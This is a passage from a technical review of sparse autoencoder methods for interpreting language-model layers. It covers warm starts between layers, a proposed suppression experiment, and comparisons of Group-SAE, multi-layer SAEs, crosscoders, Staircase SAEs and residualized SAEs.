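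2. Train three SAEs from scratch on layer 7 with different seeds. Remove every layer 8 feature that has a match in any of them, either by direction or by firing pattern.
3. Copy one of the layer 7 SAEs to layer 8 and fine-tune it.
4. Count how many of the remaining features the warm-started SAE recovers, and how many the sixth from-scratch SAE recovers.

The sixth SAE is essential. Even an SAE trained from scratch will miss some features that five others share, and only the difference between the two recovery rates measures suppression:

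suppression = recovery by the unused from-scratch SAE − recovery by the warm-started SAE

Suppose the five SAEs share 3,700 features and 370 of these have no match at layer 7. If the sixth SAE recovers 90% of the 370 and the warm-started one recovers 60%, the warm start has suppressed 30% of the depth-specific features, or 111. That would be less than 2% of the dictionary, so the loss could easily go unnoticed in the usual averages. With 370 features, the margin of error on a recovery rate of 60% is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 30-point gap.

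Step 2 matches features by firing pattern as well as cosine similarity because a feature that had only changed direction between layers would look new by cosine similarity alone. Such a feature is still a fair test of whether a warm-started SAE can adapt, but it isn't depth-specific, so the results should list it separately.

The experiment would also need a short from-scratch run, which the original study lacked, because a warm-started SAE may miss features only because it has trained on fewer tokens. With SAEs of the size Ghilardi and colleagues used, the whole experiment would take about as much compute as training their original 12 SAEs.

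Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire less often than stable ones, so the list would contain few of the rarest features. But for those features, there is no reliable standard to compare a warm start with.

A first version could use synthetic data, which would take less compute. In the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' two set-ups, all features were equally common, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. One could replace 5% of the true features with new ones, fine-tune the trained SAE on the changed data and count how many of the 160 new features it recovers. Repeating this with rarer new features would show at what frequency suppression begins, if it does at all.

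### Copying only part of the dictionary

If a warm start does suppress depth-specific features, the most direct remedy is to copy the features most likely to be useful and reset the others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) tested a version of this within a single layer. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries and has to reconstruct the activation with each of them, which encourages the smallest one to learn broad, common features.

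They trained such SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After each run, they estimated how much each feature in the smallest dictionary affected the language model's prediction loss, and kept the smallest set of features that together accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied only the encoder directions of this "core" into a new SAE and froze them. The decoder, the biases and all the other features started again from random values. After seven cycles, 197 features had been kept in both of the last two selections.

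SAEs built around these 197 features matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, although automated interpretability scores fell sharply when few features were active. As a control, the researchers froze 197 random encoder directions instead. These gradually became inactive during training, while the selected features stayed active.

This control suggests a check for warm starts between layers. One could copy layer 7's encoder directions to layer 8, freeze them, reset everything else and see which features become inactive. Those would be the first candidates for replacement. However, random directions are an easy case. An outdated feature from the neighbouring layer might stay active because it is still somewhat useful.

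The results don't show that partial copying saves compute. The core is only 0.3% of the dictionary, and finding it took seven training runs of 500 million tokens each. Martin-Linares and Ling wanted features that stay consistent between SAEs, not faster training. A warm start between layers would have to copy a much larger share of the dictionary to save compute, which would leave less room for new features.

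### Adding fresh features

Another option is to keep the whole copied dictionary and add random features to it. Adding 512 random features to 6,144 copied ones would raise training compute by about 8%. In the example with u and v, a random feature with a threshold near zero has about an even chance of firing on v from the start, so it can learn v without giving up anything else. The success of Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss is indirect evidence for this approach.

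Adding fresh features to a warm-started SAE would only partly solve the problem. When three old features already reconstruct a new one exactly, a fresh feature has no leftover error to learn from. Outdated features would still be in the dictionary. For a fair comparison, the from-scratch SAE would also need 6,656 features. Residualized SAEs instead subtract what neighbouring layers share before training.

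### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

A related problem occurs when ordinary neural networks are warm-started. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it. It reached 74.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 78.0% for a classifier trained on all the data from random weights, although both fitted the training images equally well. Some settings closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights had little in common with the weights they started from.

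Their remedy is to shrink the old weights and add noise before training continues:

w → λw + noise

With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, the classifier trained much faster than one starting from random weights and was just as accurate. When the second dataset was different from the first, which is closer to moving between layers, the method did at least as well as the better of a warm start and a random one.

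Ash and Adams think the method works because it balances the gradients. A warm-started classifier gets much larger gradients from new images than from old ones, and shrinking the weights makes it less confident about the old images, so their gradients grow too.

The same settings would do surprisingly little to an SAE. Most SAEs fix the length of each decoder column at one, which undoes the shrinking. Only the noise can then change a column's direction. If the noise is γ times a random column of length one, the new direction's cosine with the old one is about

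λ / √(λ² + γ²)

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) uses λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.97, so every feature would keep almost the same direction. Lowering the cosine to 0.7 would require noise about as large as the shrunken weights, which would remove much of the benefit of copying.

Shrinking the encoder might even discourage new features. If the encoder weights, biases and thresholds all shrink by the same factor, roughly the same features fire, but more weakly. This creates a large error along the old directions, which training can most easily remove by restoring the old features to full strength. Ash and Adams also solved a different problem, because their classifiers went through the same images many times and did worse on unseen ones. SAEs usually see each activation only once or a few times. For an SAE, randomly resetting selected features is more promising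 than adding a little noise to all of them.

### Matching features by index

The same inertia that may suppress new features also makes features easier to match across layers. Features keep their indices, so comparing a copy with its parent takes 6,144 comparisons instead of 38 million and needs no matching algorithm. Matching by index also works for features that have rotated too far to pass a cosine threshold, because the index still identifies the parent feature each one started from.

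SAE-Track depends on aligned feature indices. In one run on Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 15 million or fewer. The nearly 60 SAEs needed about 1.1 billion tokens in total instead of about 17 billion, and every feature could be followed through the whole series. Bricken and colleagues also used aligned indices, to find the 169 features whose directions had rotated the most.

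However, a feature's index shows only where it came from. Xu and colleagues found that some features kept their meaning throughout training, some switched to a different one, and others started as noise and only later became meaningful. They caution that SAE-Track is for studying how features develop and can't guarantee that each one stays the same.

They also considered whether early SAEs in the series might use up the available features and leave no room for the more complex ones that appear later. To check, they ran the series backwards, starting from an SAE for the fully trained model, and found that features seemed to form in much the same way. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they compared overall trends and did not count missing features. In addition, one of their two main measures uses the SAE only to choose example texts and then tracks the language model's own activations,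 so it would hardly change if an SAE in the middle of the series missed a feature.

A similar check between layers would be more informative. It would initialize a layer 8 SAE from the layer 7 SAE and a layer 7 SAE from an independently trained layer 8 SAE, then match the two SAEs at the same layer. A feature that appears in both can't be explained by one particular parent. If a feature appears only in the SAE whose parent already had it, it may be left over from that parent. The seed baseline would show how often this happens by chance.

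## Dictionaries that share or subtract what layers have in common

A warm start uses the overlap between layers only at the beginning of training and still produces a separate SAE for every layer. Other designs build the overlap into the SAE itself. Most make layers share features, but one subtracts whatever an earlier layer already predicts. Not all of them save compute, and they differ greatly in how they treat depth-specific features, which a warm start may suppress.

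### One SAE for a group of similar layers

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues train one SAE for several layers. To choose which layers share an SAE, they measure the mean angular distance between every pair of layers on 10 million tokens. They start with each layer in its own group and, at each step, merge the two groups whose most distant members are closest together. The last layer keeps its own SAE because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern.

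To choose the number of groups G, they take the largest distance D_g within each group and average these:

AMAD(G) = (1/G) Σ D_g

The rule selects the smallest number of groups, G, with an average maximum angular distance (AMAD) below 0.2, or 36 degrees. Three groups with largest distances of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.14 meet this limit because their AMAD is 0.19, even though the first group's distance exceeds 0.2. Ghilardi and colleagues based the limit on the same experiments, in which they tried every possible number of groups on three Pythia models and saw reconstruction worsen faster above about 0.2, so other model families may need a different value.

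Each group's SAE trains on a billion activations, as many as a single-layer SAE, with each activation taken from a randomly chosen layer in the group. The total compute therefore falls from A + LT to A + GT. The table also shows results from spending the reduced compute on a smaller SAE for every layer. "Loss increase" is the percentage rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

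| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | FVU, groups | FVU, smaller SAEs | Loss increase, groups | Loss increase, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.4% | 8.1% |

It's unclear whether the number of groups includes the last layer's own SAE. If it doesn't, each model needs one more SAE, and the savings drop to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

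Compared with full-sized SAEs for every layer, grouping raises the FVU by about 0.015 and the loss increase by about 0.6 percentage points in all three models. For Pythia-160M, that is roughly 16% more unexplained variance. The grouped SAEs do better than the smaller ones on both measures with the same total number of features (for Pythia-160M, 6 × 12,288 = 12 × 6,144). The lower FVU depends on the clustering, since evenly spaced groups had about the same FVU as the smaller SAEs (0.114, 0.145 and 0.189). Either kind of grouping gives most of the improvement in the loss increase, and on Pythia-160M the evenly spaced groups did better than the clustered ones, at 5.4%.

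A third option is to use the same compute to train a full-sized SAE for every layer on about half the tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found an early plateau in Pythia-160M, which suggests that this option could match grouping, but Ghilardi and colleagues didn't test it.

Grouping layers makes it harder for the SAE to learn features that exist at only some depths. In a group of three layers, a feature that exists at only one appears in the training activations a third as often as it would for that layer's own SAE, while a feature common to all three stays as frequent as before. One dictionary also has to hold the features of all three layers. Ghilardi and colleagues found that individual features usually peak at one layer and spread to its neighbours, which explains why sharing works for the features the SAE learned but doesn't show which features it missed.

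A group's SAE might also make a good warm start. One could copy it to each layer in the group and fine-tune the copies separately. Unlike a neighbouring layer's SAE, it would already have been trained on some activations from the target layer.

### One SAE for all layers

Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE is a single SAE trained on residual stream activations from every layer, with each layer's activation for a token treated as a separate example. Training it therefore takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens, but it saves storage and the work of interpreting a new set of features for each layer.

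The shared SAE reconstructs activations reasonably well. On Pythia-70m, its average FVU is 0.097, within the range of 0.067 to 0.136 for single-layer SAEs of the same size. It raises prediction loss by 0.565 on average, slightly more than the worst of those SAEs (0.54), although this average includes the last layer and the single-layer range does not. Sharing one dictionary across the whole model seems to need the full amount of training, because when Ghilardi and colleagues trained one SAE on all but the last layer with only as many activations as a single layer would supply, it reconstructed worse than any other grouping.

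Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. To test this, they turned each feature's activations on a token into shares that add up to one over the layers:

P(ℓ) = h(x_ℓ) / Σ h(x_ℓ′)

Here h(x_ℓ) is the feature's activation at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all layers. The variance of ℓ under these shares measures how widely the feature's activity is spread across layers. If a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, its variance is 0 for each token but 9 when the two tokens are combined.

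Real features behaved much like this example. In the Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues found that a typical feature's variance over many tokens was 54% to 86% of the total for all features combined, so most features weren't tied to one depth. But the variance within a single token was only about 1% of the feature's own variance. In a 12-layer model with evenly spread activity, a feature whose variance over many tokens was 70% of the total would have a single-token variance of about 0.08, the same as a feature with 91% of its activation at one layer and 9% at the next.

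Features may be active at so few layers because the model represents the same information along different directions at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this by translating activations with the tuned lens before encoding them, but features were not clearly active at more layers.

The SAE and the measure may also exaggerate the effect. With TopK, a feature switches off when 32 others exceed it, even if its direction is still in the stream. The average gives equal weight to every token on which a feature fires, so a feature that fires strongly through six layers on ten tokens, and weakly at one layer on 990 others, would look almost entirely confined to single layers. The finding is therefore better evidence about how this SAE represents a token than about how many layers the information persists for in the model.

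Counting depth-specific features is difficult because a feature can be active at only one layer for each token, but at different layers for different tokens.

### One set of features with a decoder for each layer

A multi-layer SAE gives each feature the same direction everywhere. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, let the direction change. A crosscoder reads all layers together to compute one set of feature activations, then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder:

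f = ReLU( Σ W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b_enc )

x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) f + b_dec(ℓ)

If the model moves information from direction u at layer 7 to direction v at layer 8, one crosscoder feature can represent it at both layers. A feature specific to one layer would have decoder columns of near-zero length at all the others. In an 18-layer model, crosscoders had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large budgets, however, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, so they don't replace a warm start if the aim is to reduce training compute.

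Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder around a single MLP. It takes the residual stream before the MLP as input and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups by decoder length: those present only before the MLP, those present both before it and in its output, and those the MLP newly computed. One newly computed feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its main inputs were features for individual words of that kind.

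However, decoder lengths can make a feature appear to span many layers when it depends on only one or two. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers, then zeroed one layer's input at a time and measured how much each feature's activation changed. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest, which gives 8 if a feature depends equally on every layer and 1 if it depends on only one. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2, while the same calculation with decoder lengths gave more than 7.

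Their remedy ties the layers' weights together and hides random layers from the encoder during training. This roughly doubled the measure and improved reconstruction. However, hiding layers penalises any feature that relies on a single layer, so the method would be a poor choice for finding depth-specific features.

### Staircase SAEs

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) proposes Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE reuses the features of all earlier layers and adds n new ones. The SAEs share one large encoder and decoder, but the i-th SAE uses only the first i × n features. With n = 512, the first SAE has 512 features and the second has 1,024. Each SAE has its own biases, so it can switch off an earlier feature by giving it a large negative encoder bias.

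The design has about as many weights as separate SAEs with n features each, and it damaged the model's predictions less for the same number of weights. But it takes more computation because the later SAEs are wider. Over P layers, the widths add up to nP(P + 1)/2 instead of nP, so standard training takes (P + 1)/2 times as many operations, or 6.5 times as many for 12 layers.

The main experiments used a toy model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. At any layer, 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier blocks. Fillingham and colleagues take this as evidence of reuse, but earlier blocks also make up 50% of the dictionary in the second SAE, rising to 80% in the fifth, so choosing features at random would give a similar result.

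Another variant, which is more informative for warm starts, let later layers use earlier features but not change them. These SAEs rarely used the earlier features and did worse than ordinary SAEs. This suggests that a copied feature needs fine-tuning before it is useful at the next layer, at least in a toy model where all the blocks train at the same time.

Allowing those changes makes it harder to tell where a feature comes from. A later layer can come to use a feature in the first block that the first layer no longer uses, so a feature's block doesn't prove that the feature exists at the corresponding layer. A new block may also contain features that exist at earlier layers but that those layers' SAEs missed.

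Fillingham and colleagues wanted fewer important connections between the features of different layers, so that the model's computations would be easier to trace. Their benchmark, also called SCALAR, ranks the connections between two SAEs by estimated effect. It keeps only the strongest connections and measures how much the model's predictions differ from the original predictions as the number kept increases. The absolute score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. The relative score is the absolute score divided by the number of possible connections.

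That division favours Staircase SAEs. They are wider, so a pair around an MLP has twice as many possible connections as an ordinary pair, and a pair around a whole transformer block in the toy model has 2 to 20 times as many. So the relative score would improve even if the absolute score stayed the same.

The published totals for the toy model also contain an arithmetic error. Scores for the first two layers, in units of 10,000, were added to scores for the last two, in units of 100,000, without conversion. The table gives the published and corrected totals, along with the relative improvement that the extra possible connections alone would produce.

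| SAE pairs | Absolute score, published | Absolute score, corrected | Relative score, published | Relative score, corrected | From extra connections alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, around MLPs | 19% better | 3% better | 60% better | 52% better | 50% better |
| Toy model, around whole blocks | 29% worse | 64% worse | 63% better | 72% better | 77% better |
| GPT-2 small, around MLPs | 23% worse | 23% worse | 39% better | 39% better | 50% better |

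Only the first MLP in the toy model shows a large real gain, with an absolute score 55% lower. Elsewhere, the benchmark provides little evidence that Staircase SAEs make the connections sparser.

### Training only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the overlap before training. They select a few layers and fit a matrix A_m and an offset c_m that predict the activation at each selected layer from the one before. The SAE for the later layer then trains only on the residual r, the part that this affine map fails to predict:

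h(m+1) ≈ A_m h(m) + c_m

r(m+1) = h(m+1) − A_m h(m) − c_m

The first selected layer has an ordinary SAE. To reconstruct a later layer, they apply the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's reconstruction of the residual:

ĥ(m+1) = A_m ĥ(m) + c_m + r̂(m+1)

The maps need only 500,000 tokens and little storage. In Pythia-1.4B, each has about 4 million weights, compared with 268 million for an SAE with 65,536 features. But every selected layer still needs a full training run, so the method saves no compute.

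Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma 2 9B, they used every fourth, sixth or eighth layer from layer 2 to layer 26. They report that the map explains a large fraction of the later layer's variance in both models, and that in Gemma this fraction falls as the selected layers get farther apart.

A high fraction of variance explained can overstate how much the layers share. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B and 70% in Gemma 2 9B, because a few activations are extremely large. A map that predicted this direction perfectly and explained half of the remaining variance would explain 98% of the total in Pythia and 85% in Gemma. The direction was probably less dominant in Poduval and colleagues' Pythia data, where ordinary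 SAEs explained only 82% to 90% of the variance on average. Even so, the map's accuracy outside that direction would better indicate how much the layers share.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia (k from 40 to 320) | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Average cosine with the most similar decoder direction, Pythia (k = 80) | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Rise in prediction loss with all selected layers replaced, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
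| Accuracy of classifiers that use five features, Gemma | 0.865 | 0.901 |

Residualized SAEs reconstruct less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but preserve Gemma's predictions much better. In Pythia, they preserve predictions better only at k = 160 and k = 320, while ordinary SAEs are better at very low k. Ordinary SAEs also do better in all eight Pythia comparisons on a test of removing a misleading attribute without harming the main task.

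The improvement in prediction loss is partly a result of using more features. Once a reconstruction replaces the stream at every token position of the last selected layer, the rest of the model depends only on that reconstruction. An ordinary SAE builds it from about k active features. For the fourth selected layer, the residualized version expands to

ĥ(4) = A₃A₂A₁ĥ(1) + A₃A₂r̂(2) + A₃r̂(3) + r̂(4) + constants

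which draws on about 4k features, k from each layer. With seven selected layers in Gemma and k = 160, the numbers are 1,120 and 160. Both methods use the same number of features over all the layers, but the residualized SAEs can carry forward what earlier SAEs encoded. A comparison at the same number of features behind the final reconstruction would show how much of the gain remains.

### New features and linearly predictable ones

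Subtracting the predictable part should reduce suppression, because old features no longer compete to reconstruct the same activation. But the map also removes new features that are linearly predictable, so the residual lacks some of the features specific to its depth.

Suppose two features at the earlier layer each appear on 1% of tokens, independently and with strength 1. If the later layer writes a new direction whenever at least one of them is present, the sum of the two predicts its strength except on the rare tokens where both occur. The best linear prediction explains 99.5% of its variance, which leaves the SAE almost nothing to learn from. If the layer writes the direction only when both are present, a linear prediction explains just 2%. For features with frequency p, the two fractions are

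either present: 2(1 − p)/(2 − p)

both present: 2p/(1 + p)

Residualization therefore keeps features that require a rare combination and mostly removes those that group several alternatives under one concept. The uniqueness feature that Lindsey and colleagues found after an MLP seems to be a grouping feature. If so, residualization would remove most of a feature that the layer had newly computed.

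Old features can also remain in the residual. Suppose a layer erases direction u on half the tokens where it occurs, in a way that a linear map can't predict. The best linear map keeps half of u on all those tokens, so the residual contains +0.5u where the feature survived and −0.5u where the layer erased it. Since feature activations can't be negative, the SAE needs two features to represent what is left of the old one.

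Attention can also copy information from one token to another, and a map that reads only the current token can't predict the copy. The copied information therefore looks new even if the earlier layer already represented it at the other token. Because the layers are four to eight apart, a feature in the residual could have appeared at any layer in between.

Residualized SAEs are therefore better at finding what a stretch of layers does nonlinearly than at listing the features that exist at one depth. To find depth-specific features, researchers would still need to match the residualized SAEs' features against those of SAEs for the earlier layer, with a seed baseline.

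### The designs compared

The table compares each design with training a separate SAE from scratch for every layer. The warm-start savings assume the alternating scheme on Pythia-160M with 12,288 features per SAE, the same width as in *Group-SAE*.

| Design | Training compute | Reconstruction | Alignment of features | Treatment of new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 38% less with short fine-tuning, 21% less with long | Usually slightly worse | Each feature keeps its parent's index | Fine-tuning can add them, but may miss some |
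| Group-SAE | 43% to 54% less | Slightly worse | Same features within a group, none built in between groups | Those at one layer are rarer in the training data |
| Multi-layer SAE | About the same | Similar FVU, with signs of a larger loss increase | Same features and directions at all layers | They compete with features from every layer |
| Crosscoder | About twice as much for the same loss | Better for the same total number of features, often worse for the same width | Same features, with a direction for each layer | Decoder lengths can mark them, but may mislead |
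| Staircase SAE | (P + 1)/2 times as much for P layers | Better for the same number of weights | Later layers reuse earlier features | Each layer adds a block, but later layers can change it |
| Residualized SAE | About the same, plus the maps | Less variance explained, often better predictions | No shared features, but a map links the layers | Keeps mainly what the map can't predict |
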